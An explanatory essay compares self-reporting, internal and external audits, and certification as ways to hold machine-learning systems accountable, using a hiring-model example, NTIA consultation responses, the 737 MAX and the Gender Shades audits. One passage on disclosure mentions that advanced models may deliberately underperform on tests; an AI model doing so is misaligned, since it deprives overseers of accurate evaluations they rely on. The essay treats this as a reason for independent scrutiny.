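# Certification and self-reporting as routes to accountability for machine-learning systems that affect people's lives

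## What do self-reports, audits and certificates each establish?

Machine-learning systems are programs that derive their rules from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. Employers use them to rank job applicants, banks to score borrowers, hospitals to decide which patients need attention first, and public agencies to choose which claimants to investigate. A system is influential when its outputs materially affect people's work, money, health, liberty or safety. The developer builds the system and the deployer uses it on people, though one organisation may do both.

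Most proposals for holding someone accountable when an influential system works badly start with either certification or self-reporting. In certification, an independent body examines a system, process or organisation and formally states that it meets a standard. In self-reporting, the developer or deployer makes its own statement about the system, and nobody independent checks it. Audits are structured examinations against stated criteria. They are closer to certification when outsiders do them and closer to self-reporting when a company examines itself.

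### The parts of accountability

Both routes aim at accountability, a word that people use loosely. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), likened it to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" and proposed a narrower definition, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever receives the account, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or a superior. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

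For machine-learning systems, it helps to break this relationship into a claim about the system, a standard for judging the claim, a check on whether the claim is true and meets the standard, and a consequence if the claim fails that check. Bovens doesn't list a separate standard, but a forum can hardly pass judgement without one. The political scientist Johan Olsen, quoted in the *Introduction* to a study of accountability, lists "formulating and applying normative standards" as a separate component.

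Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens thinks that an actor who faces no possibility of consequences is merely providing information. This seems right for commercial software, where a vendor can stay in business despite a great deal of debate. The forum need not impose the consequences itself. Public audit offices, for example, expose waste and then depend on parliament to put pressure on the minister. Most auditors of machine-learning systems can likewise report a fault, but a buyer, regulator or court has to act on it.

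Suppose a vendor sells a model that ranks job applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview. If the vendor claims only that "our model is fair", the claim is hard to check. Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, asked developers for verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence can make more or less likely. For example, the vendor could claim that last year the model put 30% of male applicants and 27% of female applicants on the interview list, so the women's rate was 0.90 of the men's. If the standard is a ratio of at least 0.80, the check is to recompute the ratio from the applications, and the consequence of falling short might be that the supermarket chain cancels the contract.

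### What each kind of statement adds

A self-report establishes what the vendor claims about its product. Developers often publish these claims in a model card, a short structured document on a model's intended use, test results, data and limits. The vendor knows its product better than anyone, but it also wants to sell it. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe in *Frontier AI Auditing* that statements from companies building the most capable AI models may draw on insider access but lack the credibility of statements from people without a conflict of interest, while outsiders have that credibility but often lack the access. Even an unchecked self-report has some value, because once the vendor has published a figure of 0.90, a buyer who later finds a different number has a specific claim to challenge.

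The vendor could use an automated reporting tool, software that reads the application file, computes the ratio and fills in the report. The result would be repeatable, because anyone who ran the same tool on the same file would get the same 0.90. If the toolmaker fixed the formula, the vendor also couldn't pick a flattering one, but it would still choose the file. ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), a vocabulary for testing and certification from two international standards organisations, counts work by an outside consultant whom the company controls as "first-party" work, meaning the company's own. By the same reasoning, a report from outside software that the vendor runs on data it chose is still a self-report.

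Internal auditors would also search for what the report left out. Suppose the vendor's audit team finds that the file covered only shop jobs, for which the model selected 300 of 1,000 men and 270 of 1,000 women. Warehouse jobs also drew 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and the model selected 300 of the men and 170 of the women, a ratio of 0.57. Over both kinds of job the ratio is 0.73, below the standard. The software's calculations were correct for the file it had, but the vendor's claim about last year's applicants was false because the model had put 22% of the women on the interview list, not 27%. The auditors found the gap because they could open every record the company holds, but their managers now decide whether to tell anyone outside the company.

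An external auditor has less to gain from a good result than the audited company does, but still has something to gain because the company usually pays for the audit. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) describes most third-party audits of algorithms as paid for in this way. External audit also "adds independence and loses access", according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). The supermarket's auditor might receive the applications and the rankings but not the data from which the model learned, and could then confirm the 0.57 figure without being able to explain it.

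"Externally audited" can describe very different amounts of work. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance for audits of frontier developers. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. At the highest level, they could rule out material deception by the company, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible. The same work describes an "expectations gap", familiar from other fields, between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and the narrower job auditors have.

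A certificate adds a decision on whether the model meets a standard. The certification body makes this decision by comparing the findings with the standard, and the supermarket's purchasing department can use it without knowing anything about selection ratios. After issuing the certificate, the certifier can carry out surveillance, which means repeating its checks to keep the statement valid, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate if the product no longer meets the requirements. Certification is therefore the only one of the five options with a built-in consequence. That consequence is limited because, as ISO/IEC note, a statement of conformity is not in itself a legal guarantee.

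### Terms that people confuse

A certificate contains much less information than the audit report behind it. ISO/IEC define an audit as a process for determining the *extent* to which something fulfils set requirements, so it naturally produces a list of findings. For certification, someone then reviews the findings, decides whether they demonstrate that the product fulfils the requirements, and issues a statement to that effect. The audit report would show that the hiring model scores 0.90 for shop jobs and 0.57 for warehouse jobs. The certifier might refuse a certificate for the whole model and grant one for shop jobs only, and a buyer who didn't read the certificate's scope would have no reason to suspect a problem with warehouse jobs.

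People use these terms less consistently than the definitions suggest. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of research on audits of whole AI systems, reserves "audit" for work by independent auditors who apply a standard or certification to system-level risks. Fewer than 5% of the studies it covers refer to an established standard or certification, and over 66% of the audits in them are concepts or proposals. It concludes that most of this work resembles evaluation more than formal audit. ISO/IEC are less strict about independence and also use the word for internal audits. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" for examinations of the technology and "assurance" for work that also covers the company's processes, partly to avoid the punitive overtones of "audit". A claim that someone has audited a system therefore means little unless readers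 know who did the audit and what criteria they used.

Accreditation is a formal third-party statement that a certification body is competent and impartial and works consistently. ISO helps to write ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI, but certification bodies issue the certificates. One of these is the British firm BSI, which was the first that UKAS, the United Kingdom's accreditation body, accredited to certify against the standard, according to BSI's *ISO/IEC 42001* page. Accreditation bodies apply a separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, which includes rules on how much time an audit needs, on surveillance, and on suspending or withdrawing certificates, according to iTeh Standards. The accreditation bodies' international association, the International Accreditation Forum, closed on 1 January 2026, and its *What is certification?* (2021) page now refers readers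 to the Global Accreditation Cooperation. None of the organisations above the certifier in this chain tests a hiring model. Accreditation is a reason to trust the certifier's work in general, but it can't widen what a particular certificate covers.

The certificate may not cover the product at all. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate is evidence of the process an organisation uses to govern its systems, as *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) explains. Checking whether a particular system behaves as it should requires a separate engagement. The vendor could have sound procedures for assessing risks and handling complaints, earn the certificate honestly, and still sell a model with a ratio of 0.57 in warehouse jobs. The older quality-management standard, ISO 9001, has the same problem, so companies may not print its certification mark on their products.

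Certifying organisations is still useful because good procedures carry over from one version of a model to the next, whereas a product test describes a single version that the vendor may replace next month. Brundage and colleagues argue that an audit confined to a model or system can miss risks that arise from a company's governance, so they want auditors to examine the whole organisation. A rejected applicant, however, needs evidence about the model that ranked the applications.

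Either kind of certificate depends on who wrote the criteria. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, quotes a complaint about certifications from the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the American trade union federation. The institute says they generally establish only that development followed a promised set of guidelines, which a developer, company or industry body typically wrote. If the vendor could set the threshold at 0.50, its warehouse rankings would pass. The legal scholars Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu call the use of weak criteria to misrepresent a system "audit-washing".

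Finally, disclosure alone doesn't make a vendor accountable. Suppose the vendor publishes the 0.57 on its website, but the supermarket chain doesn't read the page, rejected applicants don't know that a model ranked them, and no regulator has asked about it. The vendor has been transparent, but nobody has made it answer for the figure. Bovens makes this point about open government, which can give a forum information but doesn't guarantee that any forum will examine it. NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024) treats disclosure as an input whose effect depends on liability law, regulation and customers' ability to use the information. NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024) describes a chain that runs from information through independent evaluation to consequences. Publication alone can start that chain if a buyer reads the figure and cancels, or if a claimant's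 lawyer uses it in court.

### The options side by side

The table gives each option in its usual form.

| | Who gathers the evidence | Who chooses the criteria | Who sees the result | What follows from a bad one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report | The developer or deployer | The same organisation, unless a law or template fixes them | Whomever the organisation shows it to | Nothing automatic; the organisation may fix the fault or leave the figure out |
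| Report produced by software | The tool, from data that the developer supplies | The toolmaker defines the measures; the developer picks which to run | Whomever the developer shows it to | Nothing automatic; the developer can change the model or the data and run the tool again |
| Internal audit | The company's own auditors, with full access | Management, sometimes from a law or outside standard | Management and the board; outsiders only if the company publishes | Management decides whether to act |
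| External audit | An independent auditor, within the access available | The audit contract, a law or a standard | The client; the public if the contract or a law requires it | The client, a buyer, a regulator or a court has to act |
| Certificate | A certification body | Whoever wrote the standard | The public sees the pass and its scope; the findings usually stay with the company | The certifier refuses, suspends or withdraws the certificate, which costs sales if buyers or the law insist on one |

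Real arrangements mix features of these rows. Ghanem and Al-Bander treat independence as a matter of degree. Their scale starts with self-review, followed by review by a second team in the same reporting line, then by an outside organisation that the audited company pays. At the top is an auditor whom someone else appoints and pays and who has enforceable rights of access. Brundage and colleagues include, among the forms that auditing could take, an internal audit whose results the company publishes at least in part. The formal term for a company's own statement that it meets a set of requirements is "declaration", and an outside body may well have written those requirements.

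Self-reporting and certification are therefore best seen as the ends of a range, and a developer can move a long way toward certification while still writing its own report. The vendor of the hiring model might fill in a regulator's template, so that it no longer chooses the criteria itself. It might use an outside firm's software to compute the ratio for every category of job. It might also keep the application file and agree that an independent checker can pick its report at random in a later year and run the numbers again. These steps would make it much riskier for the vendor to leave out the warehouse jobs.

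## Why should someone other than the developer check a system that affects lives?

The vendor of the hiring model has little reason to accept an independent checker unless a buyer or a law insists on one, and whoever insists should be able to say why. The case for outside checks rests on five premises:

1. The people whom an influential system affects usually can't inspect it or refuse it.
2. The developer knows more about the system than they do, and gains from a favourable report.
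3. Important details are confidential, so publishing information can't replace giving experts access.
4. Other industries learned, often after people died, not to rely on companies' own word.
5. Outside checks find faults that developers then fix.

Advocates often leave the last premise unstated. Without it, the other premises show only that a developer's word is weak evidence, and an outsider's word might be no better.

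People draw two conclusions from these premises. The stronger is that nobody should use an influential system until an independent body has certified it. The weaker is that governments should let outsiders examine such systems and make sure someone funds the work. The premises are fairly sound, but they support the weaker conclusion much better.

Many of the objections come from the United States, where NTIA asked for public comments in April 2023 and heard from companies, trade groups, unions and researchers.

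### Which systems the argument covers

A film recommender doesn't need an auditor, because a viewer who gets a bad recommendation notices and picks something else. The hiring model is different because a wrong output can keep someone from getting a job, the applicant can't choose another model, she can't tell whether the output was wrong, and a single fault affects everyone who applies. A system with all four features is influential enough for the argument to apply. Systems with one or two are harder cases. For example, a chatbot that drafts letters may reach millions of people, but most of them can read the letter before they send it.

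In a submission quoted in NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), IBM proposed judging a system by its intended use, the number and circumstances of its end-users, how much they rely on it, and how automated it is. These criteria are sensible, but the user of the hiring model is the supermarket chain, so a test based mainly on users could miss the applicants.

When NTIA published its recommendations in March 2024, its head, Alan Davidson, told reporters that the government should require independent audits of the highest-risk systems. Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024) gives his example as systems that directly affect physical safety or health, while Axios' *NTIA calls for high risk AI audits* (2024) describes the category as systems that directly affect rights and safety. A hiring model affects applicants' rights but hardly their physical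 safety, so whether it needs an audit could depend on which wording is used. Davidson added that high risk would look different in each sector, which is probably right but leaves the hardest decisions to whoever writes each sector's list.

### Can affected people look after themselves?

For the warehouse jobs, the hiring model rejected 830 of 1,000 women and 700 of 1,000 men. Because the model rejected most men too, a rejected woman learns almost nothing about the gap from her own result. She would need the records of about 2,000 other applicants to discover it, and she can avoid the model only by not applying.

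As the customer, the supermarket chain can inspect the product and decide not to buy it, and buyers do protect affected people when their interests coincide. But the chain mainly wants to fill its vacancies, and as long as it gets enough good candidates from the model, it loses very little by not interviewing the others. Discrimination law gives it a reason to care about them, provided that somebody discovers the discrimination.

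Many buyers also can't judge the product themselves. Brundage and colleagues warn that this leads to adverse selection, in which careful developers pay for safety work while careless ones make similar claims more cheaply. They are writing about the most capable general-purpose models, but a vendor of hiring software may also be tempted to make safety claims without paying for the work.

### What the developer knows and what it gains

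The usual reason to doubt a developer's assessment of its own system is conflict of interest. A company rushing to release a product may press its safety team to narrow the tests or sign off early. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, told NTIA that letting developers certify their own software was a clear conflict of interest.

Brundage and colleagues also argue that outsiders should check even a completely honest company, because people who build a system together tend to share assumptions about how it can fail and may stop voicing doubts. Government testers in Britain and the United States examined some frontier models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. The developers presumably didn't want to ship those problems, but had missed or underrated them.

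Industry groups replied that the developer's superior knowledge counts in favour of self-assessment. TechNet, BSA and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, which represent businesses, and Workday, which sells software for managing staff, told NTIA that internal evaluation was more developed than outside auditing. NTIA's *Required Evaluations* (2024) lists similar objections to compulsory audits. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, which represents American health insurers, said third-party audits were not yet a mature way to detect or reduce bias. HRPA, writing about employment, said there were no mature and accepted standards for evaluating a system's fairness. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted the government to let industry assess itself.

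NTIA agreed that internal evaluation was more mature than outside assessment, which still needs much development. According to Brundage and colleagues, as of December 2025 most outside evaluators of frontier models had only the access that ordinary users have, and their assessments were one-time reviews of companies that had volunteered.

The immaturity of outside auditing is a weak reason to leave the checking to developers, because auditing will stay immature as long as few companies have to buy it. In consumer products, enough demand for testing eventually produced qualified laboratories. The objection is also weaker against some checks than others. HRPA is right that nobody can responsibly certify the hiring model as fair without an accepted standard, but an auditor with the complete application records can still find that the vendor's published ratio is wrong.

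The developer's knowledge is most useful as the starting point for an outside check, which is how NTIA expects self-assessments to work in many cases. As a compromise, BSA proposed that the law require developers and deployers to conduct internal impact assessments instead of independent audits. This would stop a company from skipping the assessment, but the company would still decide whether its own answers were good enough.

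### Why publication isn't enough

If outsiders know too little about a system, the easiest remedy is to make its developer publish more. NTIA also recommended some disclosure, including "AI nutrition labels" that would describe a system's training data, limits and appropriate uses.

Brundage and colleagues argue that transparency alone can't justify trust in frontier developers. Many details that matter for safety are legitimately confidential, and outsiders need expertise to interpret them. For example, a detailed account of how a model might help someone make a biological weapon could itself help someone make one. Some systems run only inside the company, or go to selected customers with fewer safeguards, so tests of the public product can miss them. Companies rarely publish the precise conditions of a test or disclose whether they softened or withheld bad results. Brundage and colleagues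 expect public information to become less useful, because models will grow more complex and may deliberately underperform on tests. They propose giving auditors confidential access and having them publish conclusions that outsiders can rely on.

Much less of this applies to the hiring model. The vendor could publish its selection ratios for every kind of job without endangering anybody or giving away much of commercial value. But it can't publish the evidence behind them, because the application file holds thousands of people's work histories. So even in this simple case, the public would have only the vendor's claim, and someone with access to the file would have to check it.

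The most interesting objection in the NTIA submissions came from BSA, which warned that if companies had to publish their internal assessments, they would carry out less thorough ones and find fewer problems. The American Property Casualty Insurance Association made a similar point, and NTIA accepted that pressure to disclose might work against rigorous self-examination. The concern is plausible, because people are often less candid in writing when they know a lawyer might read it.

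But the objection is mainly to publishing internal reviews, and an auditor bound by confidentiality can read one without releasing it. Staff may still be less candid because they will know that an outsider will read what they write. When developers can't easily or securely give outsiders enough access, the research group ARC suggested that they publish which dangerous capabilities they test for, how they test, and what they would do if they found one. Outsiders could then criticise the method while the detailed findings stayed private.

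HRPA also worried that audits might violate intellectual property rights. One answer is "structured transparency", which the organisation OpenMined described to NTIA. Under this approach, auditors may run only specific queries on a company's data and never receive the data itself. For the hiring model, an auditor could find out how many men and women the model selected for each kind of job without seeing any applications.

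### What other industries show

Brundage and colleagues draw much of their case from older industries. Drug companies didn't need approval to sell a medicine until after the sulfanilamide disaster of 1937, which killed more than 100 people. In aviation, by contrast, industry leaders championed the 1926 American law that introduced some certification, because they thought aircraft wouldn't reach their commercial potential without federal safety standards.

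The Boeing 737 MAX, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified in March 2017, is a more recent warning. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the nose down. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the House Transportation Committee's Democratic staff, blamed Boeing's technical assumptions and lack of openness, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA.

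According to Brundage and colleagues, the FAA had delegated so much of its work that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts itself. Some Boeing employees were supposed to represent the FAA's interests, but in internal surveys 39% perceived undue pressure from management and 29% feared consequences if they reported safety concerns. Fear of managers can suppress bad news just as fear of publication can, so this also bears on BSA's point about candour.

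The case is awkward for advocates of certification, however, because a government body had certified the aircraft. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020) quotes the committee's finding that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was broken. An outside check is worth having only if the checker is free to refuse approval and knows enough to tell when it should.

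People who draw lessons from disasters also tend to overlook industries that got by without outside checks, because industries that added them after a catastrophe are easier to remember. The European Union lets manufacturers declare that many products meet its safety rules, but requires an outside assessor for high-risk ones. Manufacturers must test their products, keep technical documentation and accept legal responsibility, and the authorities spot-check what is on sale. Brundage and colleagues consider this combination effective. The history therefore supports outside assessment where failure is dangerous. For other products, it suggests that a company's own declaration can be enough if the company must keep evidence and faces penalties for being wrong.

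### Do outside checks get faults fixed?

The best-known direct evidence on whether outside checks improve machine-learning systems concerns software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. In 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on faces chosen to balance gender and skin tone. According to MIT Media Lab's *Gender Shades*, all three did worst on darker-skinned women, with error rates from 20.8% to 34.7%. For lighter-skinned men, Microsoft's error rate was 0.0% and IBM's was 0.3%. The researchers sent their findings to the companies in December 2017 and publicly named the companies in February 2018.

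Buolamwini and Raji (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos. The three companies named in the first audit had all released new versions within seven months of it, and their error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Amazon's error rate for the same group was 31.37%, and Kairos's was 22.50%. The table shows each product's overall error rate and the gap between its error rates for the groups on which it did worst and best.

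| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between groups, 2017 (points) | Gap between groups, 2018 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Megvii | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 |

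Comparing named and unnamed companies can't establish that the audit caused the difference between them, because nobody chose at random which companies to name. Buolamwini and Gebru picked their targets partly for market share and influence, and such companies might have improved anyway. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too. The first audit had also affected Kairos, which responded to it publicly. A proper experiment might be to test forty vendors, publish the results for twenty chosen at random, test all forty again and compare the changes.

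The follow-up shows that the companies could fix most of the fault quickly, so poor lighting or image quality for darker skin did not excuse it. There are also signs that the audit contributed to the improvement. IBM and Microsoft both referred to it when they released their new versions, and Amazon released an update after auditors had published results for its product. *Saving Face* (2020) reports that Amazon's and Microsoft's smallest disparities were in gender classification, the task on which both had faced public audits. The audits probably caused a good part of the improvement, but we can't tell how much from five companies, two of which have no starting figure.

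*Saving Face* also warns, based on the same pattern, that companies may fix only what outsiders publicly measure. For example, a hiring vendor criticized for its shop rankings might fix those but not its warehouse rankings.

IBM's own figures illustrate why outsiders had to do the retest. IBM ran a replica of the audit on its new version and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, but the follow-up found 16.97%. IBM had included only results above a 99% confidence threshold, while the researchers took the software's more confident guess for every face it detected. IBM's figure may well have been accurate for the cases it counted, but a customer who relied on it would have seen more errors than expected.

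### Certify first, or let outsiders look?

The face-classifier audits support the weaker conclusion. Nobody issued a certificate, and the researchers needed no inside access because they used the products as any software developer could. They did need time, money and a willingness to take legal risks. Auditing commercial software in this way may breach its terms of service or the American Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, and Brundage and colleagues want legal safe harbours for good-faith research.

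Certifying every influential system before use would require much more, starting with an agreed pass mark and enough competent certifiers. Even then, Brundage and colleagues warn, an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. Delay also does harm if the new system is better than what it replaces. If a triage model would catch urgent cases that a hospital now misses, patients are harmed each month that certification delays its use. The argument for certifying before use is most convincing where a later check would come too late, as with aircraft and medicines. By contrast, a supermarket that wrongly rejects an applicant can still invite her to an interview next month, though she may have lost a month's wages by then.

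A weak certificate could leave affected people worse off. Brundage and colleagues note that a favourable audit could help a company defend itself in court by showing that it followed best practice. That is fair if the audit was thorough, but if it wasn't, the company could still use an official-looking document against a rejected applicant. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, a response to the many American proposals of 2026, warns that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people".

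The weaker conclusion also has a gap, because voluntary scrutiny tends to happen where companies welcome it or the press will notice it. Researchers tested Microsoft and IBM because they are large and well known, but an obscure hiring vendor might go unexamined for years. A public registry of high-risk systems, which NTIA suggested, would at least help researchers find systems to test.

This is why some commenters wanted checks to be compulsory. The AFL-CIO called for mandatory audits, and the research organisation GovAI wanted outside audits of foundation models, the general-purpose models that others build products on, before and after release. OpenAI thought voluntary commitments were enough for matters such as testing before release. The accounting firm PwC, which sells assurance work, proposed requiring companies to disclose any third-party assurance or explain that they had done no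 accountability work. Not all supporters of regulation favoured audits. NTIA's *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024) quotes three advocacy groups, Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC, which argued that frameworks relying mainly on auditing tend to strengthen the industry's leaders and overburden small businesses.

NTIA settled on a mix of internal and independent evaluation, with outside checks for the riskiest systems and legal requirements where necessary. The premises justify going about that far. For the hiring model, a law could give an independent auditor access to the full application records, and the supermarket chain could keep using the model unless the auditor found a reason to stop.

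## How is a machine-learning system audited and certified?

An auditor who obtained the hiring vendor's application records would still have to decide what to examine and what counts as a fault. There is no single agreed procedure for auditing machine-learning systems, but most proposals follow roughly the same order. The auditor and the client fix the scope and intended use, choose criteria and agree on access. The auditor then collects evidence, tests the system and writes a report. If the client wants a certificate, a certifier decides whether the findings justify one, monitors the system afterwards, and withdraws the certificate if the conditions that justified it change.

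TÜV Austria, a testing and certification company, has used a procedure of this kind on commercial systems. It began the work in 2019 with the machine-learning institute at Johannes Kepler University Linz. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (Winter, Eder and colleagues, 2021) describes the resulting catalogue of about 200 requirements, and *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) updates it and lists mistakes that the auditors found. TÜV Austria certifies systems against its own requirements. The scheme is not accredited, and passing it doesn't count as the outside assessment that EU law requires for some systems.

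### Scope and criteria

The developer first receives the list of requirements and looks for gaps in its own work. Auditors and developers then meet to define what the certificate will cover. Schweighofer and colleagues want the definition to include the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for inputs, and a procedure for drawing random cases. For the hiring model, the procedure might be to pick at random from all the applications that the supermarket's website received in a given month. The procedure lets a second auditor repeat the test and makes clear which applicants the result applies to.

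TÜV Austria's auditors have found developers who trained and tested systems only on data from Germany, Austria and Switzerland but meant to use them across Europe. An audit's scope can also cover the wrong version of a system. Brundage and colleagues warn against auditing a company's most visible or best-behaved system and treating the result as typical. The hiring vendor might submit its standard model for inspection while the supermarket uses a version adjusted for warehouse jobs.

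How strict the criteria are depends on how much harm a failure could do. Winter and colleagues set out four criticality levels, and the worst possible consequence of any kind determines the level. At level 1, a failure harms nobody. At level 2, it could do limited and temporary harm. At level 3, someone could die or suffer permanent injury, and at level 4, many people could. The 2021 catalogue went only as far as level 2, and TÜV Austria still certifies only supervised learning, in which developers train a model on examples with known answers.

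A triage model, which decides which hospital patients need attention first, would have been at level 3, which the early catalogue did not cover. The hiring model is harder to place because level 2 includes ethical violations only if they harm no identifiable person, and a rejected applicant is identifiable. The catalogue thus left out many of the systems with the strongest case for an outside check.

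Some criteria need a numerical threshold, which Schweighofer and colleagues call a minimum performance requirement, such as making the correct decision in at least 99% of cases. In conventional engineering, the risk analysis usually takes the likelihood of a failure as given. Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that the risk analysis for a learned model must instead set this likelihood as a target. Before testing the triage model, someone therefore has to decide how many urgent patients it may miss.

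Developers usually come to an audit with their own definition of quality. *Pragmatic auditing* (Benbouzid, Plociennik and colleagues, 2024) counts more than 20 ways to measure the quality of a machine-learning system, many of which contradict each other. An auditor who checks only the developer's preferred measure will miss whatever that measure leaves out. One remedy is for the developer to write a structured argument for why the system is good enough, which the auditor then tries to refute. Auditors can also devise their own tests, though this makes audits harder to compare.

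### Access and evidence

Auditors get some of their evidence from the developer's disclosures, such as a model card, and the rest from experiments they run with access to the system or its data. They have to take a model card largely on trust, but can check parts of it by querying the model.

Benbouzid and colleagues carried out two trial audits and had trouble getting data and models in both. The first audit concerned a nearly finished system that recommends settings for a safety component. The auditors couldn't get the actual data or all the models from its development because some were no longer accessible. The second concerned the vision system of a care robot, which was still so early in development that the relevant data and models weren't available yet. Because an audit can come too late or too early to get this material, the developer has to start keeping records well before the audit.

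In the first trial, the system showed engineers a ranked list of settings. The auditors also suggested a useful test, which was to shuffle the list and see whether the engineers would still pick the top entry when a better one was further down. Testing the model alone would not measure this, although the engineers' choices determine which settings the component gets.

TÜV Austria's auditors read the documentation, interview the people responsible for each process, and then inspect technical records such as test reports and measurement results. They look at how the developers built the model because some mistakes produce excellent scores and can't be detected from the scores alone. Winter and colleagues cite a group of research papers that reported near-perfect predictions of premature birth. The researchers had duplicated the rarer cases before dividing their data into a training set and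 a test set, so the models were tested partly on cases they had been trained on.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors work on the company's premises or on monitored devices to protect valuable models and private data. If a company still refuses access without a good reason, they want the auditor to draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do.

### Why ordinary software certification doesn't carry over

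A certifier of ordinary software can compare the programmers' rules with a specification. If a bank's software must never allow a withdrawal larger than the balance, the certifier can look for the line of code that prevents it. A triage model has no such line, because its behaviour depends on all of the thousands or millions of numbers set during training. *Model Reporting for Certifiable AI* (Brajovic, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers often choose machine learning because the problem is too complex for anyone to formulate and solve by hand. In those cases, the certifier also has no complete specification to check against.

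Winter and colleagues object to calling such models black boxes because anyone with access can reproduce every calculation. But reproducing a calculation doesn't show that the answer is right, and success on a few inputs doesn't show much about similar ones. According to Nessler and colleagues, a model may handle three or four inputs properly and fail on another that lies between them.

A second difficulty is that people disagree about what some of the properties mean. Suppose that 60 of 100 loan applicants in one group would repay, and 40 of 100 in another. A model that predicts repayment perfectly would approve 60 applicants in the first group and 40 in the second. It would make no errors in either group, so it would be fair by a standard of equal error rates. But it would fail a standard that required the second group's approval rate to be at least 0.80 of the first group's, because the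 ratio would be only 0.67, and more testing can't settle which standard to use.

Results also depend on which cases the auditor tests the system on. For example, the overall error rates of the face classifiers that Buolamwini and Gebru tested depended heavily on the mix of photographs. Nessler and colleagues compare a learned model to a knife that cuts most vegetables but fails on one variety of apple. The knife's failure rate would probably differ between private and commercial kitchens, because it depends on what each kitchen cuts as well as on the knife.

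### Certifying data, process and model separately

*Rethinking Certification for Trustworthy Machine Learning-Based Applications* (Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues, 2023) proposes separate assessments of the training data, the training process and the model in operation. For each of these, the certifier specifies a property, the thing that should have it, and a way to collect evidence. The definition of the property has to include how to check it. For example, "robust" means little without specifying which attacks the model must withstand.

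The scheme was tried on a program that detects malicious software. The property checked was the program's robustness against attackers who disguise their software to get past it.

| What they assessed | Requirement | Finding | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | No examples that an attacker planted to distort the model | None found | Pass |
| Training process | Two techniques that strengthen a model against manipulation | Developers used neither | Fail |
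| Model in operation | Catches more than 95% of disguised malicious software | Caught none | Fail |

Users might reasonably care only about the last row, but Anisetti and colleagues answer that the other rows help explain it, because the weak training process accounts for the weak model. This is plausible, although one example can't show that the two techniques would have fixed the detector. A bigger worry is that the scheme allows a separate certificate for each part, so the vendor could truthfully advertise certified training data for a detector that missed every disguised program.

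Nessler and colleagues put much less weight on training data. They call it a fallacy that a representative training set guarantees a fair model, and they would let developers build the training set however they like if the finished model passes a proper test. They are probably right about everyday use, since the triage model affects a patient through its decision, not its training set. But evidence about the training process is more useful when the concern is deliberate attacks. Attackers choose their inputs, so a random sample of past cases is a poor guide to what they will try next.

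### How many cases does a test need?

Suppose a certifier wants to show that the triage model misses fewer than 1% of urgent patients. The certifier draws urgent patients at random, and the model classifies all of them correctly. If the true miss rate is p, the model has a chance of 1 − p of getting any one patient right, and a chance of (1 − p)ⁿ of getting n independent patients right in a row. To find the 95% upper bound, the certifier looks for the miss rate at which a flawless run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

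(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 300 flawless cases, the upper bound is about 3/300, or 1%.

The table uses the exact formula. Its third column allows the model one mistake, and its last column assumes that one arriving patient in 20 is urgent.

| Miss rate to rule out | Urgent patients needed, no misses | Urgent patients needed, one miss | Arrivals needed to find enough patients for the flawless test |
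|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 | About 580 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 | About 5,980 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | About 59,900 |

Making the guarantee ten times stronger takes about ten times as many cases. Someone also has to establish the right answer for every patient, perhaps by having several doctors review the records, so the main expense may well be the doctors' time. Schweighofer and colleagues report that one typical mistake in real audits is using a test set too small to support confident conclusions.

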